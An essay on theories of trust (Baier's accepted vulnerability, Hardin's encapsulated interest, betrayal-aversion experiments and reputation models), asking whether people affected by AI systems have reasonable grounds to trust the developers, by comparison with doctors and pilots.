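# Why trust in AI systems is hard to establish: vulnerability, aligned interests, and the comparison with doctors and pilots

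## What trust is, and the argument about AI developers

To trust someone is to leave them able to harm you while expecting that they will not. An airline passenger's life depends on pilots she has probably never met and whose work she could not check, yet she rarely feels that she is taking a gamble. The philosopher Annette Baier described this attitude in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), naming "pilots, drivers, doctors" as people to whom we hand over our bodily safety "with scarcely any sense of recklessness".

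Philosophers who study trust ask what it is, how it differs from merely counting on something to happen, and what makes it reasonable. Baier complained of a "strange silence" on the topic among earlier moral philosophers. A large literature has developed since then, including experiments by economists. The same questions now arise about artificial intelligence (AI). An AI system may help decide who gets a loan or how a hospital treats a patient, and the people affected have usually never dealt with the company that built the system. Doctors and pilots are a useful comparison because they also have great power over people who cannot judge their work.

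### Handing something over

Baier models trust on the act of entrusting: A trusts B with C, where C is something A values, such as a child, a secret or her own health. A cannot look after everything she values alone, so she has to let other people close enough to help, which also puts them in a position to do harm. What A entrusts to B also limits what B may do. Baier's example is a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple. Even if he means well, he has acted in an untrustworthy way, because the parents entrusted him only with the care of their child.

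Within those limits B has discretion, the freedom to decide how to look after C. A patient, for example, cannot tell the surgeon where to cut. Baier notes that even a child sent to post a letter has some discretion, since the mailbox may be sealed and the parent relies on the child to respond sensibly. Discretion makes trust useful, but it also lets a careless surgeon or plumber pass off a bad result as the outcome of an honest judgement. The client cannot tell the difference, goes on trusting, and may suffer further harm. The truster therefore also risks harm that she never notices.

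Baier defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". The truster is vulnerable because the trustee could hurt her; she knows this, or would admit it if she thought about it, but does not expect it to happen. Baier adds "lack of good will" in a parenthesis, so a trustee who does not care about the truster is also a danger. This matters for companies, which can injure people they have never considered. Baier says explicitly that a trustee may be a firm or a nation. Five years later, in *Trust*, her Tanner Lectures at Princeton, Baier (1991) spoke more broadly of accepted vulnerability to another's power to harm one, which she called inseparable from the power to look after some part of one's good.

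Trust can go wrong through incompetence as well as through ill will or indifference. In the lectures, Baier imagines a therapy exercise in which a patient lets herself fall backwards into the arms of a fellow patient, who means well but is too weak to hold her. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* lists relying on the other person's competence, as well as their willingness, among the conditions of trust. A trustworthy person is competent and suitably motivated to do the particular thing they are trusted to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a neighbour whom one may sensibly trust to water the plants but not to look after one's daughter.

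### Trust and reliance

To rely on something is to plan on it behaving a certain way, whatever the reason. People rely on chairs, on the weather and on each other's habits. According to a well-known story, Immanuel Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his daily walk. Baier observes that if he had slept in one morning, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them. He kept his routine for his own reasons and did not owe it to them. Similarly, if an alarm clock breaks overnight and its owner misses her train, she has nobody to blame except perhaps the people who made the clock.

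Baier also points out that "we can still rely where we no longer trust." Her example is shoppers who learn that somebody has poisoned food on the shelves of their local shop. They may keep buying food there because they have nowhere else to go, relying on the new security guards to deter poisoners and on the shopkeeper's desire for profit to keep him careful. Reliance and trust can also coexist, since the same customers may rely on the shopkeeper's desire for profit and also trust him to want them unharmed.

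On this view, trust differs from mere reliance because it exposes us to betrayal. Kirton, in *Matters of Trust as Matters of Attachment Security*, illustrates the difference with two pairs of flatmates. John, who is too busy to shop, plans to help himself to the food that Elis always leaves in the shared fridge. Maria, just as busy, accepts Izzy's offer to buy her dinner. If there is no food, both go hungry, but Maria also learns something about how much she matters to Izzy. Kirton adds, however, that people can be betrayed without trusting. Someone who rightly suspects a partner of cheating has still been betrayed. Exposure to betrayal therefore distinguishes personal dealings from relying on people as we rely on clocks, but trust also requires an expectation of good treatment.

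People sometimes react to objects as if the objects had betrayed them. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, a paper on measuring the dislike of betrayal, traces research on this dislike to a study in which people chose between cars with different airbags. The researchers wanted to examine the norm that a safety device should not cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Some writers have concluded that betrayal does not require human intention. A driver injured by an airbag may feel worse than the owner of a broken clock, but the manufacturer promised protection, so it is hard to say how much of the driver's resentment is directed at the airbag rather than the manufacturer.

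### Why watching closely reduces trust

Suppose A trusts B to drive straight home after work, then secretly follows B's car the whole way to make sure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as an example of checking that ends the trust. A still expects B to go home, perhaps with more confidence than before, but no longer leaves it up to B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that past some threshold, the more a person monitors and constrains someone, the less she trusts them. Neither work gives an exact threshold, but a glance at the clock when B is late surely falls below it.

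The reason is that trust gives the other person discretion. In Baier's later work, to trust someone is to let them decide how best to serve one's welfare on some matter, and to wait a while before asking them to account for what they did. Baier describes a wife who controls the family's money and employs reliable spies. The wife can count on her husband's fidelity because he does not dare to stray, but she is relying on a threat, not trusting him. Someone who trusts can still ask for an account later, and Baier treats asking at a bad time as one way trust can fail.

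Some precautions leave trust intact. A parent who lends a teenager the car and buys extra insurance reduces the cost of an accident without interfering in how the teenager drives. Similarly, checking a surgeon's record before an operation informs the decision to hand over control without taking any back. Trust and evidence are therefore compatible, although Baier warned that trust is a fragile plant that may not survive an inspection of its roots.

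What philosophers call "therapeutic trust" challenges the idea that trust always carries the possibility of betrayal. Parents show this kind of trust when they leave a teenager in charge of the house or the car, believing that the teenager may well abuse the privilege but hoping that the experience will eventually make the teenager more responsible. If they return to a wrecked house, disappointment seems more fitting than a sense of betrayal, since they half expected it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the case also counts against theories on which trusting someone to do something requires believing that they will do it.

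The parents seem to be trusting the teenager, not just acting as if they did, because they hand over something valuable, allow real discretion, and do not stand over the teenager. They lack the confident expectation in Baier's definition, but they go ahead because the trust itself may do good. This reason hardly applies to surgery or flying, where people do not extend trust in order to improve the surgeon or pilot.

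### Is betrayal worse than bad luck?

If trust differs from reliance, as Baier thought, people might treat a risk of betrayal differently from an equal risk of bad luck. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) tested this in *Trust, risk and betrayal* with 145 participants at Harvard. In their trust game, the first player could take a sure $10 for each player or let the second player decide the outcome. The second player then chose between $15 for each of them and a split that gave the first player $8 and the second $22. A "risky dictator game" had the same payoffs, but a random draw replaced the second player's choice. A third group faced the same gamble with no second player.

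The experimenters did not simply ask people whether they would take the risk. They asked for the lowest probability of the good outcome at which the first player would accept it, a figure they called the minimum acceptable probability. If the true probability, which participants did not know, was at least that high, the risky option went ahead; otherwise the player received the sure $10. Writing *U* for the value a person puts on each outcome, the threshold should be

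(*U*(sure) − *U*(bad)) / (*U*(good) − *U*(bad)).

For someone who cares only about the dollars, the threshold is (10 − 8) / (15 − 8), or about 0.29. If betrayal hurts beyond the lost money, *U*(bad) is lower in the trust game than in the other two, so the threshold is higher.

| Condition | What settled the outcome | First players | Mean threshold | Median threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | Second player's choice | 31 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
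| Risky dictator game | Chance, with a passive second player | 29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Gamble alone | Chance, with no second player | 25 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

The trust game produced significantly higher thresholds than either of the others, which did not differ significantly from each other. For someone who otherwise values money at face value, a threshold of 0.54 implies that $8 after a betrayal is worth about as much as $4 without one. Bohnet and Zeckhauser named this effect betrayal aversion. They acknowledged that their data also fitted other explanations, such as a dislike of giving up control or of having to judge a stranger's character. But they preferred their own because employers in other experiments had paid for the chance to punish workers who abused their trust, which a dislike of losing control would not explain.

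Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008), in *Betrayal Aversion*, extended the work to Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey. They had 833 participants, including the original Americans. The effect appeared in the sample as a whole and was statistically significant in four of the six countries individually.

Other researchers have found no betrayal aversion, or the reverse. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) describes an experiment by Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning in which participants knew the odds. When 46% of the second players were trustworthy, 54.3% of participants took the risk on a person, but only 28.6% took the same risk on a lottery. At odds of 80% there was no significant difference. In *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?*, Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues (2020) matched the perceived odds in the two games across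 two studies with 841 participants and found no sign of betrayal aversion. Their participants were also more willing to risk money on a person than on a lottery.

The method of the 2004 experiment may explain part of the conflict. Polipciuc (2022), in *Group identity and betrayal*, notes that first players could imagine quite different ranges of likely probabilities in the trust game and in the games of chance. This should not affect their thresholds if they follow expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, but people often violate it. Polipciuc held participants' beliefs constant and found betrayal aversion in one experiment but not in a very similar one seven months later. By Polipciuc's reading of the literature, most studies that equalise the odds and tell participants so do not find a significant role for betrayal aversion.

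Another possible explanation is that people name a threshold in the abstract, whereas refusing to trust a real partner insults that person. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer favour a view like this in *Trust versus Rationality*. In one of their studies, participants could keep $5 or give it to a stranger. If they gave it away, it became $20, and the stranger could return $10 or keep everything. On average, participants estimated a 45% chance that the stranger would return the $10, but said they would want a 62% chance before staking $5 on a lottery with the same prize. Their own answers implied that only 30% of them should have trusted the stranger, but 64% did, apparently because they felt they ought to.

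The evidence suggests that people often treat a decision about a person differently from a bet, and that whether this makes them warier or more generous depends on how the experimenter presents the choice. It does not support a general aversion to betrayal as large as the one Bohnet and Zeckhauser measured. In *Decomposing Trust*, Engelmann, Friedrichsen and colleagues (2023) compared a trust game with control treatments that each removed one or more of the possible motives for trusting. They concluded that beliefs about the other player are a key driver of trust, and that the other motives matter only when those beliefs are sufficiently optimistic.

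### When trust is warranted

People can trust someone without having good reason to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several senses in which trust can be warranted. Trust is *justified* when it is rational, for example because good evidence supports it. It is *well-grounded* when the trustee is in fact trustworthy. It is *plausible* when the conditions for trusting exist, which they don't between people who feel only antagonism towards each other.

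Justified trust can be misplaced. A patient may find that a surgeon's licence and record are excellent without learning that the surgeon has begun to drink. Trust can also turn out well without being justified. In the study by Dunning and colleagues, 79% of the strangers chose to send money back, so participants who trusted a stranger had a good chance of being repaid, though their own estimates gave them little reason to expect it. Plausibility limits trust in a different way, because nobody can trust at will. Baier remarks that when someone who does not already trust is told "Trust me!", the proper answer is to ask for a reason.

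A person deciding whether to accept a risk must rely on justification, because she cannot observe the trustee's character directly. She needs evidence that the trustee is competent and will not misuse the power she is about to hand over.

### The argument about AI developers

The case of AI involves more parties than a consultation with a doctor does. A *developer* builds the system, a *deployer* such as a bank or a hospital uses it, and an *affected person* is someone about whom it decides or who bears its effects. An applicant for a loan may know the bank and never learn the developer's name. From the work of several authors one can reconstruct an argument that this applicant, and most people in a similar position, do not yet have good reason to trust:

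1. To trust is to accept vulnerability: one leaves another party able to do harm and expects that they will not do it.
2. Trust is reasonable only if the truster has grounds to expect competence and restraint. Grounds for expecting restraint may come from the trustee's interests, reputation or goodwill, or from duties that somebody can enforce.
3. Patients and passengers usually have such grounds with regard to doctors and pilots.
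4. People affected by AI systems usually lack such grounds with regard to the developers.
5. Trust in these systems is therefore mostly not yet reasonable.

The opening premise is Baier's. The list of grounds for trust draws on writers who disagree. Russell Hardin based trust on the trustee's own interest in keeping up the relationship, while Baier based it on goodwill. The argument is compatible with both views because it claims that affected people are short of grounds of every sort. This is hard to prove, since a single source of restraint would defeat the fourth premise if it were strong enough and people had evidence of it. The comparison with doctors and pilots also depends on how medicine and aviation actually work, and would fail if patients and passengers turned out to be trusting out of habit.

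The premises concern developers but the conclusion concerns their systems, so the argument also relies on the assumption that trusting an AI system ultimately means trusting the people who built it. Someone who thought that a system could earn trust by itself, or that a hospital's assurance was enough, would reject that assumption. The conclusion is also specifically about justified trust. If a developer were trustworthy but the public had no means of knowing it, trust in that developer would be well-grounded but not justified.

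Many affected people have also not accepted the risk. A loan applicant may not know that an AI system is involved, and a patient in the only hospital in town may have no alternative to the system it uses. They are like Baier's shoppers after the poisoning, who keep relying on the shop because they must eat. For them, the argument is about whether they would have good reason to accept the risk if asked.

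Enforceable duties fit the list least well. If a developer behaved well only because it feared inspectors and fines, then by the standard of Baier's lectures the public would be relying on a threat, as the wife with the spies does. Strict enforcement might make an AI system safe to use without making its developer trustworthy. The loan applicant might be content with that, since she first needs to avoid harm, but she would have reason to rely on the inspectors' vigilance and still no reason to trust the company.

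## Trusting people because of their interests and reputation

A plumber in a small town depends on repeat customers and on what they tell their neighbours. A householder can therefore expect careful work from him without knowing whether he is kind or honest. The political theorist Russell Hardin based his account of trust in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) on expectations like hers. On this account, the householder can look into what the plumber stands to lose by doing the job badly before she lets him in.

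### Encapsulated interest

On Hardin's account, A trusts B when A thinks that B values their relationship and wants it to continue. B then has his own reason to take A's interests seriously, and Hardin says that B "encapsulates" A's interests in his. Such trust covers only some matters. Cook illustrates Hardin's view in *Trust in Society* with someone who would let a friend manage her money while she is away, but would not leave her car or her child with the friend.

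B can develop this interest in three ways. The most common is an ongoing exchange, as when colleagues have covered each other's shifts for years and each would lose something if the other stopped. B may also care about A's welfare for its own sake, so the account covers parents and lovers too. Or B may want to protect his reputation with other people, which gives him reason to treat A well even if he never deals with A again.

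Hardin (2004), in *Internet Capital*, argues that in risky exchanges a reputation matters because of what its owner would lose by damaging it, and that it is nearly always a mistake to treat it as a record of past conduct, as people usually do. His example is John Wanamaker, who ran a department store in Philadelphia when almost all sellers left buyers to look out for themselves. Wanamaker advertised that he would take back anything he sold for a full refund, no questions asked. His customers could trust this promise without thinking him a good man, because they could see that he had staked his business on it and would be foolish to break it to save the price of one coat.

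Counting affection as an interest makes Hardin's account very broad. If a mother's love for her child is an interest of hers, then "interest" no longer means self-interest in the usual sense. That puts Hardin closer than he first appears to Baier, who based trust on goodwill. Cook notes that the definition still excludes help given purely because it is the right thing to do. Hardin accepts that trust can rest on another person's moral commitments or character, but he thinks encapsulated interest is far more common. He also accepts that B may have a strong interest in doing what A trusts him to do and still fail to do it.

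### Interests that merely coincide

Suppose two neighbours share a boiler and it breaks down. The man upstairs calls the repair company because he is cold. The woman downstairs benefits, but he is not calling for her sake. Their interests coincide only for now, and he will stop calling if he installs his own electric heating. If he wanted to stay on good terms with her, perhaps because she looks after his dog, he would keep calling even after his own flat was warm. A pilot on board the plane shares the passengers' danger in roughly the way the upstairs neighbour shares the cold.

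The economist Robert Sugden (2014), in *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit*, draws a related distinction with two games. In both, player A can hold on to some money, which leaves each player with 0, or send it to player B. If A sends it, B can return a share, which leaves each of them with 2, or keep everything. In the Trust Game, keeping everything gives B 5, while A loses 1. In the Market Game, both players lose 1 if B keeps everything. If two purely self-interested players understood each other, A would not send the money in the Trust Game, because A would foresee that B would keep it. In the Market Game they would trade, but Sugden remarks that one might not want to call this a practice of trust.

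His example of the Market Game is a baker who hands over a loaf before the customer has paid. The customer could run, but she would probably lose more than the loaf is worth. She might be punished, the baker would refuse to serve her again, and witnesses might hesitate to deal with her. The future of the relationship therefore does much to turn a Trust Game into a Market Game, and Hardin's account relies on it too. Encapsulated interest is one way to align two people's interests. Unlike a lucky coincidence, it depends on A, since B behaves well partly because A, or people who hear from A, could stop dealing with him.

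Sugden views markets more favorably than this suggests, arguing that trading partners can intend to benefit each other even when self-interest alone would have led them to trade. A baker's honest dealing is therefore weak evidence of his motives, because a selfish baker and a fair-minded one would act the same way until they had a chance to cheat.

### How likely must good treatment be?

A person deciding whether to trust has to weigh the chance of good treatment against the stakes. The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, treats this as a decision about whether to place a bet. Let *p* be the chance that B honours A's trust, *G* what A gains if he does and *L* what A loses if he does not. Then A expects to gain *pG* and to lose (1 − *p*)*L*. If she neither likes nor dislikes risk as such, she should trust when the expected gain is larger, which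 is to say when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *L* / *G*.

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 90, the right-hand side is 9, so *p* must exceed 0.9. If the loss were only 10, *p* would have to exceed 0.5. The same rule gives the threshold of 0.29 for a player in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's experiment who cared only about money, since that player stood to gain $5 or lose $2.

Coleman illustrates the rule with a telephone call to Hambros, a merchant bank in London, late on a Friday afternoon. A Norwegian shipowner needed £200,000 within half an hour, because a shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his ship without payment and a weekend's delay would cost him at least £20,000. The manager arranged the money within minutes, without a contract or paperwork. The bank could lose £200,000 and hoped to gain the shipowner's future business. If that business had been worth, say, £10,000 to the bank, the manager would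 have needed to be more than 95% sure of repayment.

A truster seldom knows all three figures. The Hambros manager knew the possible loss exactly and the possible gain only roughly, and Coleman says that the chance of good treatment is often the least certain of the three, which is why merchant bankers put so much effort into collecting information about their clients. Information is most valuable to a truster whose estimate of *p* is near the threshold, where a small correction could change the decision. Sometimes the truster does not know the possible loss. Coleman describes a schoolgirl who did not understand what she was risking when she let a boy she hardly knew walk her home through a wood, where he assaulted her.

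The rule specifies how sure the manager has to be, but it takes *p* as given and doesn't explain why a shipowner who already has the money would pay it back.

### Why a trustee would give up a quick profit

In a single round of Sugden's Trust Game, B has no selfish reason to return anything. If the game continues, he may have one. Suppose B earns *R* in every round in which he honours A's trust and *T*, a larger sum, in a round in which he abuses it. He cares somewhat less about later rounds than about earlier ones, so he multiplies each round's earnings by a further factor δ, which lies between 0 and 1. If the business went on indefinitely, his honest earnings from the next round onwards would be worth

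δ*R* + δ²*R* + δ³*R* + … = δ*R* / (1 − δ).

Now suppose that A or somebody else discovers an abuse with chance *q*, and that a share *e* of B's business then leaves for good. By cheating once, B gains *T* − *R* immediately and can expect to lose the fraction *qe* of his future earnings. Honouring trust pays if

*T* − *R* ≤ *qe*δ*R* / (1 − δ).

If one abuse is not profitable under this condition, a series of them is not either, because B faces the same choice each time, with a business that is either intact or has shrunk in proportion.

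Let *R* be 10 and *T* be 30, so cheating gains B an extra 20. If all the business leaves after a discovery and δ is 0.9, B's future business is worth 90, and B will behave if the chance of discovery is at least 20/90, or about 0.22. If δ is 0.5, the future business is worth only 10, which is less than the gain from cheating, so B will cheat even if discovery is certain.

| Case (*R* = 10 throughout) | *T* | *e* | δ | Lowest *q* that deters abuse |
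|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| Half the business leaves | 30 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.44 |
| A fifth of the business leaves | 30 | 0.2 | 0.9 | None |
| Larger temptation | 100 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Less patient trustee | 30 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Impatient trustee | 30 | 1 | 0.5 | None |

So a trustee's interest in the future restrains him only if somebody detects the abuse, enough of his business leaves as a result, and he is patient enough to care about losing it. Because the inequality multiplies these three factors, a lot of one cannot make up for the complete absence of another. Customers with no other shop to use do not deter a shopkeeper from fraud at all, even if they discover every case of it.

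The value of δ depends on the trustee's temperament, but it also falls when the relationship is likely to end soon, because even a very patient trustee should discount a future that may not arrive. If both sides know which round will be the last, the trustee has no reason to behave well in it. The truster will foresee this and not trust him in that round, which removes his reason to behave well in the round before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Hardin worries about such endgames on the Internet, where a partner can vanish at any moment.

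The size of the temptation, *T*, also matters. Hardin asks who you would sell a house to in return for a legally unenforceable promise of large monthly payments over the next twenty years. Few people have a friend they would deal with on those terms, however long they have exchanged favours. A history of small favours shows that the friend behaves well when *T* is small, but it is little evidence of how he would behave when *T* is large.

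All this reasoning is from the trustee's point of view, and the truster may be unable to follow it. Cook reports that Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta, two contributors to her volume, say that trust is a problem because the truster doesn't know the trustee's payoffs. The truster has to rely on signs, and cheats have good reason to imitate the signs of an honest trader. A sign is useful if a cheat could not sustain it. Wanamaker's refunds were such a sign, because a shop that sold rubbish would soon have gone bankrupt paying them.

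### Paying extra for quality

The game implies that competition can remove a seller's financial reason to be honest. If competition pushes prices down to the cost of production, an honest seller earns nothing beyond what he could earn elsewhere, so he has no future profits to lose by cheating. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) shows that a higher price can make sellers keep promises that no court will enforce.

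Suppose a good jacket costs 50 to make and a shoddy one that looks identical costs 30. At a price of 50, the honest maker earns nothing, and a cheat earns 20 on every jacket until customers catch on. A higher price gives the honest maker future profits to protect. If cheating is certain to be discovered, all customers then leave, and δ is 0.9, a premium of about 2.20 per jacket is enough, because the future premiums are worth nine times that amount, roughly the 20 gained by cheating. The premium works like a bond that the seller forfeits by selling bad jackets. Klein and Leffler's general condition is that the price must exceed the costs the firm could recover if it quit, and the margin must be large enough that the future profits the firm would lose outweigh the gain from cheating.

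According to Klein and Leffler, rival makers compete for the premium by spending money on assets that have value only while customers keep coming, such as a brand name, instead of cutting the price. Advertising can therefore be informative even when it doesn't describe the product, because an expensive campaign is a sign that the firm expects to stay in business long enough to recover the cost. The sign is imperfect because buyers rarely know what a jacket costs to make, so they cannot easily tell a premium that protects quality from a price that is high because the maker is inefficient or has no competitors.

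*The Value of Reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports a field experiment in which an established dealer sold matched lots of vintage postcards, some under his usual identity and some under new identities with no track record. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more when the seller was the established identity. This premium is modest on any one sale but adds up over a career. With a δ of 0.9 from one sale to the next, losing it for good would cost the dealer about 73% of the price of a single sale. A busy dealer's next sale may be only hours away, so a δ of 0.99 is more realistic, which makes the loss about eight times the price of a sale.

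In a smaller experiment, the same researchers compared new sellers with and without bad reviews. One or two negative comments made no difference to what buyers would pay. The result concerns only beginners, but it suggests that publishing complaints does not ensure that anyone acts on them. In terms of the game, eBay made detection possible, but buyers made very little use of exit.

### Goods that buyers cannot judge

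Buyers can judge a postcard by looking at it and a restaurant meal by eating it. Some purchases are hard to judge even afterwards, and Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, called these credence goods. Car repair is a typical example. If a mechanic replaces a part that was working, the car runs just as well afterwards as it would have if the part had been faulty. The owner can't tell that the repair was unnecessary, so she leaves satisfied and may recommend the garage to her friends.

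For such goods *q* is close to zero, at least when buyers rely on their own experience. A higher price is then a poor remedy, because the necessary premium can grow so large that the customer would do better not to buy. In the example of the jackets, the premium is about 2.20 if discovery is certain, 22 if the chance is one in ten, and over 220 if it is one in a hundred, which is more than four times the cost of the jacket.

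Clients often find expert services hard to judge. Hardin points out that most people cannot fully judge the competence of their doctors or lawyers. He says much the same about his own students, who often cannot tell whether a teacher is competent but can tell how entertained they are. If clients reward what they can observe, a professional who wants a good reputation has a reason to put effort into charm and short waiting times, possibly at the expense of the work itself. A long list of satisfied clients is therefore good evidence of the qualities that clients can judge, which may not include competence.

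Baier's careless surgeons and plumbers also benefit from their clients' difficulty in judging the work. Repeated dealings do not solve this, because a client who cannot assess one repair usually cannot assess ten. Someone who compares hundreds of garages might notice that one replaces far more gearboxes than the rest, which is one reason for certification and inspection by outsiders.

### One-way and mutual trust

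In the games so far, only A has put anything at risk, and many real dealings are like this. Hardin observes that an online retailer does not need to trust its customers, since they pay before it sends the goods. Trust can also be mutual. In another of Coleman's examples, a farmer's hay baler breaks down when rain is coming, and a second farmer, whom he has never met, bales the field for him and asks only for the price of the petrol. The second farmer has given up an afternoon and can expect help when he needs it. If the two keep helping each other, each will sometimes depend on the other.

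Mutual exposure steadies a relationship partly because each side has more to lose. The trustee in the earlier example earns 10 a round. If he also gains 10 a round from depending on A, and A would withdraw that help too, he stands to lose 20 a round. The minimum chance of discovery needed to keep him honest then falls from 0.22 to 0.11. When δ is 0.5, no chance of discovery was high enough to deter him before, but certain discovery is now just enough.

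Mutual risk also gives people better evidence about each other. Hardin argues that people who have dealt with each other only when nothing was at stake may wrongly think they know each other well. After repeated dealings in which both could have been hurt, each has learned whether the other is competent and wants the relationship to last. His example is two people who start a romance by email. To go further, they must eventually reveal who they are, and by taking that risk each gives the other a reason to believe in their good intentions.

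A bond that makes a partner less inclined to cheat may also lower *e*, because someone who depends heavily on the partner may overlook a betrayal when leaving would hurt her as well. This can happen in marriages and long-standing business partnerships.

Large differences in power make things harder still, and the most important difference is in how easily each side can do without the other. If the only employer in a remote town mistreats a worker, she has nowhere else to go, so her threat to leave is empty. Even if she did leave, he could replace her, and he would lose only the difference between the profit he makes from her work and what he would make from the next applicant's. If that difference is 1 a round instead of 10, then at a δ of 0.9 her departure costs him 9 in all, and an abuse that brings in 20 is worthwhile even if he is certain to be found out. By contrast, a large firm in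 a competitive market may have a million customers and hardly notice the loss of one, but it also gains little by cheating a single customer, who can go elsewhere.

The opposite difficulty arises when the truster has too much power. Some critics say that Hardin reduces trust to A knowing what B wants and having the power to make B behave. Farrell (2004), in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, defends Hardin with Hardin's own example of a person holding a gun to someone's head. The gunman is so certain of his victim's overwhelming interest in obeying that it would be wrong to call this trust. Encapsulated interest therefore requires the truster to have enough influence to matter to the trustee, but not enough to compel him.

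Hardin could reply that this is an advantage of his account. The worker in the remote town has little reason to trust her employer, and a theory that implied otherwise would not help her. If she needs protection, she should look to the law or a trade union. This reply is persuasive about employers but less so about parents, who have far more power over a small child than any employer has over a worker. Here Hardin has to appeal to the parents' love, because the child's ability to reward or punish them plays almost no part.

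### The employer with a bad reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests Hardin's encapsulated interest account with the example of a sexist employer. He treats the women who work for him reasonably well because he wants to keep them there so that he can daydream about having sex with them. The women have an interest in not being the object of such fantasies, but he can ignore it without endangering the relationship as long as they don't know. He takes account of enough of their other interests to keep them in their jobs. He therefore seems to be trustworthy by Hardin's definition, yet the women would surely deny that he is if they found out why he had employed them. The encyclopedia concludes that Hardin has described reliability rather than trustworthiness.

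Hardin can answer that trust is limited to particular matters. The women can trust the employer to pay them on time and give them decent hours, because he has reason to look after their interests in these matters. They cannot trust him to regard them as colleagues, but Hardin's account does not imply that they should. Hardin might add that the employer's interest is fragile, because it could disappear if he lost his attraction to one of them. A woman who knew his motive would have good grounds to expect worse treatment later, so Hardin's account can explain why she should distrust him.

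These replies address the prediction of behaviour but only partly answer the objection. Suppose the employer's fantasies never fade, but he treats the women impeccably until they retire. A woman who then learned the truth would still feel that he had wronged her, even though her pay and hours had been exactly what she expected. Hardin can tell her that she was right to count on the pay, but he has trouble explaining her sense of betrayal, because none of her predictions turned out to be false. If she mainly wanted to avoid harm, the employer's stable interest in treating her well may be enough, whatever its source. But if trustworthiness requires a suitable motive, he is not trustworthy, even after many years of treating her well.

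### Trust among strangers

Hardin himself acknowledges that encapsulated interest also cannot regulate people's dealings with everyone, because nobody can take part in vast numbers of ongoing relationships. He explains this with a history of cooperation from the philosopher David Hume. In a community of one or two hundred people, everyone watches everyone else. A man who stole his neighbour's bow would gain little, since he already had one, and the whole community would soon know. In a large society, people deal with strangers they may never see again, so they need a government to enforce promises and protect property.

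This would not trouble Hardin, who thinks that modern societies depend on many devices besides trust and that calling all of them trust only causes confusion. Players of online games, for instance, can rely on one another completely without needing to trust one another, because the software does not let them break the rules. Similarly, he says that trust is not an issue in his dealings with stores and that "competence is the whole story", where competence includes a store's understanding that it needs its customers to come back.

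This last remark fits poorly with the idea that reputation is one of the sources of encapsulated interest. A shop that protects its good name seems to be doing just what the account describes, and it can do so for millions of people at once. If that counts as trustworthiness, encapsulated interest reaches much further than Hardin admits. If it is only competent self-interest, Hardin needs to explain why the same motive amounts to something more between two colleagues who swap shifts. His best answer is probably that a colleague cares about continuing the relationship with this particular person, while a shop cares about its customers in general. A shop with a fine reputation can therefore treat one customer badly, at little risk to that reputation, if she is unlikely to complain or if nobody would believe her.

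An intermediary can give people some reason to trust a stranger. The bank in Amsterdam that paid the shipyard had no reason to trust the Norwegian shipowner, but it trusted Hambros, and Hambros knew the shipowner. Coleman distinguishes a guarantor, who pays if the trustee defaults, from an adviser, who only recommends him. Hambros was a guarantor and would have lost £200,000 if the shipowner had defaulted. The neighbour who asked the owner of the second baler to help the first farmer was an adviser, and would have lost some credit for good judgement if the farmer had proved ungrateful. Someone who doesn't know the trustee should therefore ask what the intermediary stands to lose before relying much on a recommendation.

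### The wish to be thought well of

Most of the strangers in the study by Dunning and colleagues returned money they could have kept, though they were not promised any further dealings with the person who had trusted them. An interest in the relationship cannot easily explain this. The philosopher Philip Pettit has proposed another motive that might, which is that people like others to think well of them. This motive does not require them to be virtuous.

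Pettit (2004), in *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*, starts from the fact that trusting somebody is usually a visible act. When A trusts B in the full sense of the word, she relies on him, lets him see that she is doing so, and expects this to give him an additional reason to prove reliable. She may expect this because she believes that B is trustworthy and will respond to her need. But she may also expect it because she believes that he enjoys being well regarded. Her trust shows B, and perhaps other people, that she thinks well of him, and he would lose her good opinion by letting her down.

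Suppose B can gain 20 by cheating in a single round, but being seen as a decent person is worth 25 to him. He will then honour A's trust even if they never meet again, so he no longer needs the future earnings that gave him a reason to do so in the repeated game. A's trust can also help make B behave well, because it shows him that she has a good opinion of him, which he can then try to protect. A new employee whose manager hands her the keys on her first day may well take more care than one whose manager searches her at the door.

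The desire for esteem leads B to act in a trustworthy way only if he cares what A or the onlookers think and expects them to notice what he does. Pettit doubts that a belief in either trustworthiness or the desire for esteem can justify much confidence between people who know each other only through the Internet, where it is easy to hide one's identity. Other people must also be able to tell trustworthy conduct from conduct that only seems trustworthy. This problem is worse with credence goods, since a mechanic who replaces sound parts may keep his customers' esteem for his whole career.

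Not every display of reliance creates a reason to live up to it. Sugden describes a variant of his game in which returning the money would benefit A but leave B worse off than if A had never sent it. A's expectation is then gratuitous, and Sugden suggests that B might see himself as the victim of a confidence trick if he fulfilled it. People seem to distinguish between trust they ought to honour and demands merely pressed on them. A desire for esteem does not explain how they make this distinction, since a person could win a swindler's good opinion by giving in to him.

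## Trusting people because of their goodwill, commitments or duties

The customers of Baier's shopkeeper rely on his desire for profit and may also trust him to want them to be safe. Suppose withdrawing a possibly unsafe batch of baby food would cost him more than the lawsuits it would prevent. If he cares only about profit, he will leave the batch on the shelf. Customers who counted on his greed will find that they predicted wrongly, and those who believed he cared about their children will also feel that he let them down.

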